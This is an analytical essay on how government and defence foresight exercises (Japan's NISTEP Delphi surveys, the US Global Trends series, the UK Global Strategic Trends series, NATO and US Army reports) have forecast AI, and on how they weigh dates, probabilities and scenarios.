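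Part of the delay may also be specific to Japan. If an American laboratory got a diagnostic AI to work in 2028, and it was widely used in American hospitals by 2030 and in Japanese hospitals by 2034, the gap on NISTEP's form would be six years, but four of those would be Japan's lag behind the United States. Readers in other countries therefore can't assume that the same gap applies to them.

### How AI came and went as a survey topic

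In *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all twelve surveys for topics that mention AI and found 122 among roughly 10,000.

| Survey | Year | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 1987 | 13 |
| Fifth | 1992 | 14 |
| Sixth | 1997 | 10 |
| Seventh | 2001 | 5 |
| Eighth | 2005 | 1 |
| Ninth | 2010 | 0 |
| Tenth | 2015 | 6 |
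| Eleventh | 2019 | 29 |
| Twelfth | 2025 | 44 |

The number of AI topics follows booms in AI research with a delay of a few years, because the panels write their topics well before NISTEP publishes the results. The 2010 survey had no AI topics, so even good respondents could not predict when the leap in deep learning would come, which Reding and Eaton place two years later.

The search may exaggerate the dip because it finds only topics that contain "AI" or the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. It would miss a topic on machine translation or image recognition that used neither term. This may have happened in 2015, when the search finds only six topics in the whole survey, although NISTEP's *Results for the ICT and Analytics Field* has a separate section on AI. Still, if the panels of 2005 and 2010 avoided the term, that would suggest AI was out of fashion, since researchers tend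 to drop the label when it is.

The topics also changed. Recurring topics in the surveys from 1987 to 2001 included a "hybrid" AI made by joining integrated circuits to living cells, an AI modelled on the brain's thought processes, a workstation that would do a secretary's job, and a home adviser for parents and children. The recent topics are closer to products and public services, such as tools for diagnosis, drug design and checks on disinformation.

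Kishimoto and Tomizawa compare the topics by importance and not by date. They use a scale from 0 to 100, and these are some of the AI topics in the latest survey:

| AI topic in the twelfth survey | Importance to Japan |
|---|---|
| Using AI to create jobs and halve working hours | 86 |
| Producing trial designs for infrastructure and comparing the alternatives | 86 |
| Preventing the spread of disinformation | 85 |
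| Supporting the making of public policy | 85 |
| Eliminating medical errors | 84 |
| General-purpose AI at least as good as human experts | 79 |
| Measures to deal with a "singularity", when AI surpasses humans | 78 |
| AI that can explain its judgements | 76 |
| Personal AI that acts as doctor, tutor, trainer or secretary | 76 |
| AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment | 72 |

The topic on general-purpose AI is close to AGI, for which NATO's 2023 report gave no date. It is more demanding than the usual definition of AGI, since matching experts is harder than matching people in general. Respondents rated it as less important than preventing medical errors, although an AI as good as any expert could presumably help with those too. They rated AI that does science lower still. They seem to have rated each topic by the problem it names and given little weight to what a general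 capability would make possible in other fields.

The topics on work show how the expected effects changed. In 2019 the panels asked about a society in which AI is so widespread that 30 per cent of working-age people do not work, and respondents rated its importance at 62. The later topic about new jobs and shorter hours scored 86. Respondents may have rated the more attractive future higher because the form has a question about a topic's importance for Japan but none about whether it would be good or bad.

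### AI against batteries and floods

Half of the 44 AI topics in the latest survey score 80 or more, but none of the five highest-rated topics overall is about AI. *Coexistence by Merging and Crossing Boundaries* (Koiwai, 2026) lists these five on NISTEP's own index, which runs from 0 to 2. Recovering resources when making batteries ranks first at 1.95. Three of the others concern floods and severe weather, and the remaining one is about keeping intruders out of the control systems of infrastructure and cars.

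NATO's experts gave AI three of their five "revolutionary" ratings, but they were answering a different question from NISTEP's. NATO asked how much a technology would change military capability, while NISTEP asked how important each topic is to Japan at present. Japan has frequent floods and few raw materials, so the answer NISTEP got is unsurprising. Some of the top-rated topics, such as systems that predict when a river embankment will fail, could also use a good deal of AI even though it isn't in their names.

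AI is much more prominent when NISTEP lets experts name technologies themselves than when it asks them to rate national importance, where AI ranked below flood warnings. Before the Delphi survey, NISTEP ran three rounds of a horizon scan, in which members of its expert network described developments they were watching. It received more than 2,300 responses. Kurogi (2025) notes in *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight* that many were about AI, and that a good share of those came from people outside computer science.

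Experts' importance ratings also change with the news. NISTEP finished its 2019 survey shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic and then repeated part of it. The score for a portable sensor for infectious disease rose from 1.00 before the pandemic to 1.44 after it, which put it sixth. NISTEP's *Perspectives of Science and Technology in the post COVID-19 era* found that experts also tended to move early topics even earlier and late topics later. Technologies for automation and online activity were among those that might come sooner. Some of these changes were sensible, because the pandemic did push people to work online, but it probably changed the prospects of topics 20 years away less than it changed the experts' mood.

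### What happens in the second round

Even in an anonymous survey, the group's median can influence experts' answers. An expert who said 2045 and then sees that most colleagues said 2032 may move to 2038 out of doubt, or to avoid feeling foolish.

Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured the effect in the 2015 survey. The spread narrowed for about half of the topics, and the expected date moved later by two or three years for about a fifth. Experts with early dates seem to have changed their answers more often than those with late dates. If both groups had simply moved towards the middle, the median should have stayed roughly where it was.

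That could make the forecast better, since enthusiasts often give early dates, or worse, if the few people expecting early arrival are the ones who know about a new result. The science ministry itself says a weakness of the method is that it buries minority opinions, which makes breakthroughs hard to catch. This is a serious problem for AI, where a handful of researchers may know about a promising method well before the rest of the field takes it up.

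RAND's procedure partly remedied this by passing on the reasons for extreme answers. NISTEP gives respondents an optional 250-character comment box, but the feedback it describes is the first-round tally. An expert in 2024 could see that some people had chosen a much earlier band, but not why. Summarising the reasons of thousands of respondents across 836 topics would have been very hard in the three weeks between rounds, though language models might make it practical next time.

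Respondents who drop out can also narrow the spread. Between the two rounds in 2024, 1,312 people left. If those with unusual views were more likely to leave, the second round would show more agreement even if nobody had changed an answer. Analysts can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left. In the tenth survey, NISTEP also studied the range of opinions before they converged, to look for possible innovations not visible in the final medians.

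### Who counts as an expert

Respondents rate their own expertise on each topic as high, medium or low. "High" can mean that they currently work on the subject, and "low" that they have read a specialist book about it or heard an expert talk. The 4,761 experts therefore include people who were closer to informed readers on some of the topics they rated.

Keeping non-specialists' answers has some advantages. Specialists know most about the technical obstacles, but their careers and funding are tied to the field, so they may expect a technology too early. Outsiders have less reason to be optimistic. NISTEP records the level of expertise for each answer, so it can compare the two groups, which NATO's published charts do not allow.

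The second date, for adoption, is probably a weaker estimate than the first, for technical progress, even though both rest on the same number of answers. In the eleventh survey, 67 per cent of the respondents were academics and about 87 per cent worked in research and development, according to the Institute for Future Engineering. They are the right people to estimate when a diagnostic AI might work. But whether hospitals will buy it depends on insurers, regulators, doctors and patients, and a panel of researchers has no special knowledge of these groups.

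The 2015 survey covered 932 topics and drew about 4,300 experts. NISTEP's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* reports that information technology researchers rated their field as highly important but found many of its topics uncertain and in need of ethical safeguards. Surveys that question only AI researchers, and ask them for probabilities, address this uncertainty more directly.

### Other countries

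According to a chronology by CIGS, a Japanese think tank, South Korea and Germany held their first national exercises of this kind in 1993, and Britain and France followed in 1994. South Korea now looks ahead to 2045, the same end date as NATO's latest report.

Germany based its first survey on translated questions from Japan's fifth, so any difference in the dates must come from the experts and not from the wording. But the two surveys also shared the same gaps. If the Japanese panels had overlooked a development, the German experts were not asked to date it either, and comparing the two countries' answers would not reveal the omission.

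### How many of the old topics came true

A topic has to keep its meaning for 20 or 30 years, and many AI topics don't. In 1997, 2001 and 2005, NISTEP's panels considered an "artificial intelligence chip" that understands emotions. A program that recognises emotions from a voice or a face might do what the panels had in mind, but it runs on an ordinary computer rather than a special chip, and people disagree about whether recognising an emotion counts as understanding it. The secretary's workstation of 1987 has the same problem, because software could take over the whole job without anyone building such a workstation.

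The assessors of old surveys have to decide such cases, and the usual solution is a middle category. When NISTEP ran its ninth survey in 2009 and 2010, it also had the topics of the first five surveys checked. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives these results for the position about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
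|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The institute reported that about 70 per cent of the topics came true at least in part, while a later report from the same institute puts the figure at about two thirds. The share that came true in full is much lower and falls with every survey, from 28 per cent to 10. If partly realised topics count as half, the first survey scores 46 per cent, the second 52.5 and the fifth 39, so the overall decline is far less steep.

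One possible reason for the decline is that the early topics were easier. NISTEP describes the 1970s and 1980s as a time when Japan was catching up with other countries, and it is safer to forecast a technology that already works abroad. Assessors may also have been stricter with recent topics, whose details people still remember.

These percentages don't measure how accurate the dates were. A topic that experts expected in 1985 counts as realised even if it happened in 1990, while one they expected 28 years after the survey counts as unrealised if it hasn't happened by the 20-year check, although it isn't due yet. The rate also depends heavily on which topics the panels chose, and a panel could raise it by choosing unambitious ones. A proper test of the dates would compare each topic's forecast year with the year it happened, as some researchers have done for other technology forecasts.

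In 2022 NISTEP commissioned another check, covering the fifth to seventh surveys, which together had 29 AI topics. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the assessors first judged each topic, then searched public sources for evidence on those they had marked as wholly or partly realised. They referred topics they could not judge objectively to NISTEP's expert network and settled the final verdicts in meetings. This procedure guards against counting too many topics as realised. However, the assessors did not search in the same way for evidence on topics they had marked as unrealised, so they could have missed a system already in use abroad or inside a company.

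## Narrative assessments by the US intelligence community and the UK Ministry of Defence

Like Delphi surveys, narrative assessments draw on the views of experts, sometimes thousands of them. But the writers decide for themselves what the answers mean and then describe the future in prose. Most assessments also include a few scenarios. The best-known examples are the American *Global Trends* and the British *Global Strategic Trends*, which comes from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank.

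### How the reports are made

The sixth edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2018, took more than two years. The centre's Futures Team began in early 2016 by looking for gaps in earlier editions. It ran an online survey and searched for the subjects researchers had published on most since 2014, much as NATO did with its counts of papers. A workshop chose 39 topics, and the team later added three. Each topic went to one team member, who held workshops and interviews and usually commissioned at least one outside paper. The team then merged 27 themes, along with oceans and space, into five chapters. Officials and academics in more than 40 countries commented on the findings, and a separate group inside the centre checked them for contradictions and weak evidence.

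A machine learning specialist may well have offered a date for some development. But that date could then have been dropped when the chapters were merged and people who knew little about machine learning commented on them, because a vaguer sentence is easier for everyone to accept.

For the seventh edition, *GST 7* (2024), the team tried out large language models, always cross-checking their results, and dealt with more than 10,000 people and 47 academic institutions. That is more than twice as many people as completed Japan's latest Delphi survey. But NISTEP can report how many of its respondents chose each period, while a reader of *GST 7* can't tell whether a sentence about AI reflects the view of thousands of people or of the officer who drafted it.

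These assessments also avoid dates because they cover many subjects and are not presented as forecasts. Their topics range from migration to the Antarctic, and the section on AI takes up about four of the 445 pages in the seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024). The ministry's short summary of that edition starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, which began in 1997, was meant to help each new administration write its national security strategy. In the last edition, the council said its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040".

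Words such as "likely" could partly replace numerical probabilities if readers knew what they meant. In the early 1950s Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. American intelligence agencies now define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and British analysts define it as 55 to 75 per cent.

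The editions of *Global Strategic Trends* that looked to 2036 and 2040 had a key that tied "likely", "may" and similar words to ranges of probability. The centre stopped assigning probabilities in 2014. It explained in the 2018 edition that such figures would be "simplistic, and probably misleading", given how uncertain the future is. That edition still uses "likely" throughout, but readers have to guess how strong a probability it means.

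### Disruptive Civil Technologies and the editions to 2035

To prepare for *Global Trends 2025*, the US National Intelligence Council hired the consultancy SRI Consulting Business Intelligence to identify the six civil technologies most likely to strengthen or weaken the United States by 2025. The consultants gathered 102 candidates, discussed them online, grouped them and screened them against the council's criteria. The council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) lists the six they chose: treatments that slow ageing, energy storage materials, biofuels and bio-based chemicals, clean coal, service robots, and the "internet of things" (everyday objects with a network connection).

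AI was not among the six. Three of them concerned energy, and the price of oil had passed $100 a barrel for the first time that winter. The news may have influenced the consultants, as it did Japan's experts during the pandemic.

AI does appear in the chapter on service robots, where the consultants named it as the main barrier to truly intelligent robots. They thought such robots unlikely by 2025, though they expected the sensors, motors, power supplies and basic software for disruptive robots to be ready by then. They wrote that robots would not transform geopolitics "unless a massive advance in AI technologies occurs".

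By that reasoning, AI was a strong candidate for the list, since an advance big enough to transform geopolitics through robots would also affect work that needs no robots. To count as disruptive, a technology only had to be capable of noticeably changing one element of national power, even for a short time. The most plausible explanation for the omission is that the consultants did not expect the advance within 15 years. If so, leaving AI out was in effect a forecast that nobody had to write down or defend.

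The consultants also wrote four scenarios for robots, based on how fast the technology advances and how much governments and companies want to pay for it. They called AI the "key differentiator" between the scenarios where the technology advances quickly and those where it advances slowly.

| Scenario | What happens to AI and robots by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Niche Products | AI research moves too slowly, funding falls, and robots remain specialised |
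| Quasi-Autonomy | Progress is only steady, but simple home robots sell well and attract investment |
| Lost Patience | Major advances in AI come too late to keep investors interested, and other products benefit |
| Autonomous World | Breakthroughs produce intelligent robots, which take over some skilled work |

In the Niche Products scenario, the American company iRobot faces so much competition from China that it sells its home-robot business in 2015. The consultants needed only a plausible story here, not a forecast. But in the same chapter as the four scenarios, they also wrote that truly intelligent robots were unlikely by 2025, which told readers that Autonomous World was one of the less probable futures.

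The council's next edition, *Global Trends 2030*, put far more emphasis on technology than the four earlier editions had, according to Defense Media Network, a defence news site. The council sorted the important technologies into four groups: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. AI had no group of its own and was covered mainly through data analysis, robots and self-driving vehicles.

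The 2017 edition, *Paradox of Progress*, looked to 2035 and included AI in its summary of the main global trends. The council warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust. The emphasis had changed significantly since 2008, from AI as a missing component to AI as a threat to jobs. The forecast is hard to check because the council did not say how to measure how fast an economy can adjust.

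### Global Trends 2040

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), to which the council belongs, published the last edition, *Global Trends 2040*, in March 2021. Its technology chapter has separate sections on AI, on materials and manufacturing, and on biotechnology, three areas chosen after consultation with technology leaders. *Global Trends 2040* expects these to combine with other technologies, such as energy storage and fast networks, in a "hyperconnected" world where sensors and devices link almost everything.

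The US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2040, published in 2021, said that by 2040 AI would improve health care, transport, education, everyday software and crop yields. It also said AI would transform almost all industries and give an advantage to armed forces that adopted it. Most of these statements use "will" without qualification, but they are so broad that they would be hard to prove wrong. Refuting the health care claim, for example, would require showing that AI had improved no part of health care by 2040. Software was already being used to read medical scans and plan delivery routes in 2021.

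The same chapter contains much more precise forecasts about other subjects. According to the chapter, biotechnology could affect 20 per cent of global economic activity by 2040, and the number of connected objects could grow from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. Both forecasts built on existing measurements. For biotechnology, governments had published estimates of the size of the biological economy, and the forecast extended the growth in those estimates. AI had no agreed unit of measurement, but the chapter could have used the share of companies using AI or the scores of AI systems on a standard test.

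The assessment gave no estimate for AGI, which it defined as a system that may match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn. A chart with a time axis from 1970 to 2060 shows examples of narrow AI, from antilock brakes to autonomous vehicles, and a note beside AGI reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". A year earlier, Reding and Eaton had at least told NATO that AGI was unlikely within 20 years. "Unclear" could mean a probability of 2 per cent or 90 per cent, and a defence planner would act very differently in each case.

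ODNI listed "runaway AI" as a possible threat to life on a global scale, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and described such events as "low-probability, high-impact". This is compatible with its judgement that the arrival of AGI was unclear, because a runaway AI would also require its makers to lose control of it. But ODNI didn't explain in the chapter how it concluded that the probability of both happening was low when it found the first unclear.

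The National Intelligence Council ends the edition with five scenarios for 2040. In the first, Renaissance of Democracies, partnerships between governments and companies bring rapid technical progress to open societies, while China and Russia stagnate. In the others, the international system drifts without a leader, the United States and China prosper as rivals, the world splits into separate blocs, or a food catastrophe pushes states into cooperation. AI is in the background as one of several technologies that countries compete over, and none of the scenarios is built around AI advancing much faster or slower than expected.

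The council had admitted that it didn't know when AGI would arrive. Planners use scenarios for such questions, where the uncertainty is large and the answer would change a great deal. But the five scenarios prepare readers for several kinds of relationship with China and only one rate of progress in AI.

### Global Strategic Trends: from automation to AI

The British series first covered AI in connection with jobs. The fifth edition, which covered the period to 2045, was published on 30 June 2014, according to the government blog post *Horizon Scanning* (2014). One of its 13 themes was "Automation and work".

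By the 2018 edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, AI had become a subject in its own right. The report lists "harnessing artificial intelligence" among 16 areas with great potential for profound change to humanity, along with automation at work. It says AI would enable machines to perceive, reason, solve problems, learn and plan, and could challenge traditional ideas about work, "and maybe even human purpose". It gives no dates for these abilities and doesn't specify how well a machine must reason for the forecast to count as correct. By contrast, its population forecast has both a figure and a date, around 9.8 billion people by 2050.

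The writers were more careful about adoption, whose pace they expected to depend on culture, government policy and commercial developments. They wrote that policy, not technology, would determine whether a human has to approve the use of lethal force. This implies that machines will be technically able to use lethal force without human approval at some point before 2050.

The 2018 edition also has a chart that places the 16 areas by impact and by uncertainty, meaning how sure people were that the effect would happen. The placements are based partly on a crowd-sourced survey, and the size of each marker shows how much the assessments differed. The chart therefore presents judgements about AI in a form close to NATO's ratings, but it has no dates and no numbers on its axes.

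*GST 7*, which looks to 2055, lists 22 global trends, one of which is that societies and economies "will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". Its section on AI covers deepfakes, biased training data, language models such as ChatGPT, and AI that runs on a device without needing a connection to a data centre. *GST 7* expects AI to keep developing faster than the rules for it.

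*GST 7* also considers AI that can write its own code or develop itself. This is the closest that the section comes to AGI, a term it doesn't use. Many AI researchers regard such a system as important because it could speed up AI research, including work on its own successor. *GST 7* discusses it mainly as a way to make computer games more personal and to create virtual holidays and jobs in virtual worlds. It then discusses devices that read brain activity, which could let software interpret people's thoughts "before they become conscious reality". Both technologies could cause very large changes, but they get less analysis than the film industry's use of dead actors, which has its own box.

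As in the American report, the precise figures in the Ministry of Defence's report are about things other people had already counted. The report cites an estimate that the world will produce 181 zettabytes of data in 2025, up from two in 2010 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). It says that, "going by this trend", the total could surpass 32,500 zettabytes a year by 2055. But the amount grew about 90-fold in those 15 years, and another 30 years at the same rate would bring it to almost 1.5 million zettabytes, about 45 times the report's figure. The lower figure may reflect a sensible expectation that growth will slow, but in that case it doesn't follow the trend.

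The ministry has written follow-up papers on some of these reports' findings, and part of that work is classified. The classified work may therefore include estimated dates for AI developments that the public editions leave out.

### The dated statements side by side

These are some of the most specific public statements about AI and automation in the two series and the 2008 study, including the words that express how likely each outcome is.

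| Source and year | Date | Exact words | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | 2025 | "truly intelligent robots are unlikely to emerge by 2025" | unlikely |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | 2025 | "unmanned systems with a much greater level of autonomy will have been implemented" | will |
| *Global Strategic Trends*, 2018 | 2050 | "machines will play an increasing role in the workplace" | will |
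| ODNI, 2021 | 2040 | AI applications "will benefit almost every aspect of life" | will |
| *GST 7*, 2024 | 2030 | AI's capacity "will surpass that of a human on image-based tasks" | likely |
| *GST 7*, 2024 | 2030 | "The number of edge artificial intelligence devices could triple" | could |
| *GST 7*, 2024 | 2055 | language software "may be helping to break down language barriers between different societies" | may |
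| *GST 7*, 2024 | "longer term" | AI that codes or develops itself is "not an implausible development" | not implausible |

The assessments tend to use weaker wording for more specific claims. They use "will" for statements that would be true in almost any future, and "could" or "may" when they name a quantity or a particular effect. A statement that something "could" happen isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. For example, if the number of devices that run AI without a distant data centre only doubles by 2030, it was still true in 2024 that it could have tripled.

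The statement about language barriers is also odd because free translation software was in daily use around the world by 2024, so the statement had arguably come true 31 years early. Its prediction for 2055 was qualified with "may", which gave planners almost no information.

Only two of the eight statements can almost be scored. One is the consultants' 2008 judgement about robots, which has a date and a probability word but no test for a "truly intelligent" robot. The other is the claim that AI is likely to surpass people on image-based tasks by 2030. It needs a list of tasks, because software had already beaten people on some image-recognition tests by 2015, while other tasks, such as interpreting a confusing photograph, were much harder. The evidence for this claim is also weak, since the footnote leads to a news article about GPT-3, a text-only language model, matching college students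 on reasoning problems.

In British intelligence, "likely" usually means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent. The assessment does not state whether it uses the word that way in this forecast.

### NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis

NATO's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* comes from a similar process. NATO Allied Command Transformation involved 800 people, mostly through seven workshops between October 2022 and November 2023, and reduced 170 trends to seven drivers of change. One driver is "The Age of AI", although the analysts consider climate breakdown the most consequential. They expect AI and other emerging technologies to reshape states, societies and armed forces "with unprecedented speed", but give no year for this in the main findings. They also began with four possible worlds, discarded the one with few disruptions and much cooperation as improbable, and named a future of "pervasive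 competition" as the most likely. Ranking the scenarios is to their credit, because the ranking could prove wrong. However, they also describe the future they ranked most likely as the most demanding for NATO, and say that they deliberately concentrated on risks, so it is hard to know how much that focus influenced the ranking.

### The end of Global Trends

The council's Strategic Futures Group had drafted a new edition of *Global Trends*, due in 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group in a reorganisation of her office, and the draft remained unpublished.

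In a fact sheet on the reorganisation, ODNI said the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and that members of the intelligence agencies' "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. ODNI also said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials instead told the *New York Times* that some of the material, especially on the threat of climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

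Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, made the criticism in his article *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He pointed out that earlier editions had identified possibilities such as a global pandemic and more international migration well in advance.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the draft without seeing it. ODNI could have supported its case by publishing the text with its objections. The fact sheet's language about a deep state doesn't help readers judge whether the analysis was poor. Even if the draft was as bad as ODNI said, that would justify rewriting it but not obviously ending a series that had run since 1997.

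The last public edition came out 20 months before ChatGPT, so the series ended without one written after language models came into wide use. Its last published judgement on AGI was that the matter is "unclear".

Nothing comparable appears to have replaced it by late 2026. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has sections on AI and quantum computing but deals mainly with threats over the following year. That makes it much less useful for deciding what kind of aircraft or headquarters the country will need in the 2040s than for responding to near-term threats.

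### Scenarios without probabilities

Both series rely on scenarios for the questions they can't answer, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the reader has to decide.

Some decisions don't require probabilities. The 2018 *Global Strategic Trends* called data management vital to exploiting AI. An armed force that puts its maintenance records and sensor data in order will benefit if AI advances quickly, and will still have better records if it doesn't. Scenarios are useful for finding steps like this, because planners can test each proposal against every future and keep those that work reasonably well in all of them.

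Scenarios can also stop planners from settling on a single expected future. That edition introduced its scenarios after readers complained that a report based on trends made the future look too smooth. A planner may ignore a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by a certain date, but a few pages describing what would happen to the ministry are harder to dismiss. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* applies this thinking to the most extreme cases. Its main conclusion is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or even superintelligence within five years.

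Most large decisions involve a trade-off. Suppose that a ministry can spend £1 billion now on redesigning its headquarters for AI that does most staff work by 2035. If that AI arrives and the ministry hasn't prepared, catching up will cost £5 billion. If it doesn't arrive, the £1 billion is wasted. Preparing is worth the money when the probability of arrival is above 20 per cent, since a fifth of £5 billion is £1 billion. Two scenarios, one with the new AI and one without it, show the ministry that it has a decision to make, but it can't choose between the options without an estimate of that probability.

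The ministry doesn't need an exact figure, because experts who put the probability at 40 per cent would give the same advice as experts who put it at 70. This weakens the argument that probabilities are misleading because the future is so uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason not to claim that the probability is 43 per cent, but it doesn't prevent anyone from saying that it is well above 20.

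Planners cannot really avoid the question by preparing for a "full range" of futures either, because the range has no natural end and someone has to decide which futures are too improbable to include. NATO's analysts did this openly when they discarded one of their four worlds. Other teams do it when they choose their scenarios' subjects, and they rarely explain the choice.

The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the 2024 edition, for example, describes five pathways to a future world order. In one, shared threats such as climate change push states to cooperate. In the others, the present system survives, a bloc led by China takes the lead, trade breaks down and a regional war follows, or weak governments lose ground to companies, cities and criminal networks. The summary lists signs to watch for in each pathway, and some concern technology, such as a global agreement on regulating it. It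 does not mention AI in any of the five. The ministry expects economies to become dependent on AI, yet it implicitly assumes in these scenarios that the pace of AI will not decide which world emerges.

The complaint that scenarios can't be wrong is strongest when they cover opposite outcomes. The same summary lists five "parallel and contradictory trends", including innovation and stagnation, cooperation and confrontation, and the weakening abilities and strengthening roles of states. Someone looking back from 2055 will find evidence for each of these whatever happens, though all may be fair descriptions of the world. Pillar's praise for the early warnings in *Global Trends* has a similar weakness. A series that describes dozens of possibilities over 20 years will include some that come true, and without probabilities readers can't tell whether its writers expected a pandemic or only listed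 it as a possibility.

This also makes it hard for the writers to improve, because they learn very little when they describe five pathways and the outcome is a mixture of them. If they had instead called ten developments "likely" and only three had happened, they would have learned that they were overconfident.

The ministry's signs to watch for are a partial remedy, because they are small events that either happen or don't. For one pathway, the ministry lists "New member states are admitted to NATO". If it added a date and a rough probability to each sign, it could keep its scenarios and still find out within a few years how good its judgement was.

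Two projects from July 2026 deal with AI more directly. The UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to rapidly accelerating progress with large economic effects. Unlike the scenarios in *Global Trends 2040* and *GST 7*, they vary in how fast AI progresses. Their horizon is four years instead of 20 or 30, so they will be of limited use to someone planning an aircraft.

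The second is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, titled *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. It asked foreign policy experts to predict how the most capable AI systems, and the arrangements for governing them, would affect the global order by 2035, and plotted their answers on a grid of four possible worlds. These experts have no special knowledge of how fast AI will advance. But the plot shows which worlds they expect and how much they disagree, and in 2035 readers can compare the answers with what happened.

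## Reports that combine other forecasts or rate technologies one by one

A defence ministry can form a view of the next 30 years by looking for what published forecasts have in common, or by asking one analyst to go through the technologies in turn. Neither method requires it to survey experts or write its own scenarios.

The US Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends* (2016) combines 32 forecasts that governments, companies and think tanks had published over the previous five years. They include the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030*, the 2014 edition of the British *Global Strategic Trends*, and reports by IBM and the McKinsey Global Institute. The strategy firm FutureScout prepared the report for the Army's research and technology office. The fifth edition came out in 2019.

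### How 32 forecasts became 24 trends

FutureScout's analysts copied 690 passages, each describing one trend, from the forecasts into a spreadsheet. A program removed punctuation and common words such as "the", then counted the remaining words in each passage. It gave extra weight to words that were frequent in one passage but rare in the others, because such words best indicate its subject. It then calculated how similar each passage was to every other and grouped the similar ones. Two passages about swarms of drones would probably end up in the same group, even if one came from the French defence ministry and the other from Deloitte. The analysts corrected the groups by hand, partly because the program couldn't handle words with several meanings.

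They ended up with 24 trends in science and technology and six background trends, such as urbanisation and climate change. They ranked the 24 by how many reports mentioned each one, leaving out two reports that had no detailed technology forecasts. They also calculated each trend's share of the 472 passages about technology. These are some of the results:

| Trend | Reports that mention it, out of 30 | Share of technology passages |
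|---|---|---|
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 23 | 10.6% |
| 3D printing | 19 | 5.3% |
| Analytics | 16 | 6.1% |
| Cyber | 15 | 5.7% |
| Medicine | 14 | 6.4% |
| Human augmentation | 13 | 6.1% |
| Internet of things | 13 | 6.1% |
| Quantum computing | 7 | 2.5% |

Robotics ranked first among the 24 trends, but AI is not on the list. The analysts put machine learning under robotics, automated image analysis under analytics, and networks of smart machines under the internet of things, so readers can't tell how many of the 30 reports discussed AI. Adding the counts for these trends would count some reports more than once, since 23 reports mentioned robotics and 16 mentioned analytics, so at least nine must have mentioned both. AI might have ranked first if the analysts had put all these passages under one heading.

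The ranking measures how much attention each trend received. The analysts argue that trends with more attention are more likely to have a broad effect, although they concede that experts can fall for hype. But some of the sources were short-term lists, which are weak evidence about 2045. Gartner contributed its top ten trends for 2016, and three of the reports were editions of Deloitte's annual *Tech Trends*. The analysts also meant to exclude narrow forecasts, yet they included a think-tank report called *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which was almost certain to cover robots.

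### What the Army expected by 2045

The US Army's analysts expected robots and autonomous systems to be commonplace by 2045. Robots would care for the elderly, deliver groceries, harvest crops and maintain infrastructure. Software agents would find patterns in huge datasets, automate business processes, and work in customer service and teaching. The analysts warned that these systems could displace hundreds of millions of workers and cause social unrest. On the battlefield, robots would become effective partners for soldiers, and some adversaries might give them complete autonomy.

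The description of software agents is fairly specific for 2016, but the timing is vague. The analysts chose 2045 as the end of their study period and did not estimate when each development would arrive, so software that took over customer service in 2022 would fit the forecast as well as software that did so in 2044.

Merging sources can also hide disagreements between them. In the entry on quantum computing, the analysts write that practical applications are possible within five to 15 years (2021 to 2031), but also that real-world applications might not appear until the mid-2040s. They write in one chapter that global energy demand will grow by 35 per cent over 30 years, and in another that it will double by 2045. A Delphi survey would have shown such differences as a wide spread of answers, but a reader who sees only one of two conflicting passages here would not know about the other.

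### O'Hanlon's ratings for 2040

*Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (O'Hanlon, 2018) rates technologies one by one. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, begins with the physical limits on each technology. He then reads the scientific and military literature, makes a first estimate, and asks experts, including some at the American weapons laboratories, for comments. He grades each technology's expected progress as moderate, high or revolutionary. O'Hanlon had used the method in a book published in 2000 that covered 29 technologies. For the new forecast he kept those and added ten, including "artificial intelligence and big data".

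Radar shows how useful the first step can be. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line, so the curve of the Earth hides distant targets. At the horizon, the beam just touches the surface, at a right angle to the Earth's radius R. For a radar at height h, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance d to the horizon:

(R + h)² = R² + d², so d² = 2Rh + h²

The Earth's diameter, 2R, is about 8,000 miles, and h² is small enough to ignore. The distance in miles is therefore about 90 times the square root of the height in miles. From an aircraft nine miles up, a radar can detect a ship about 270 miles away. The atmosphere bends some beams and can add up to 30 per cent to this range, but improving the radar can't overcome the limit because the Earth blocks the beam.

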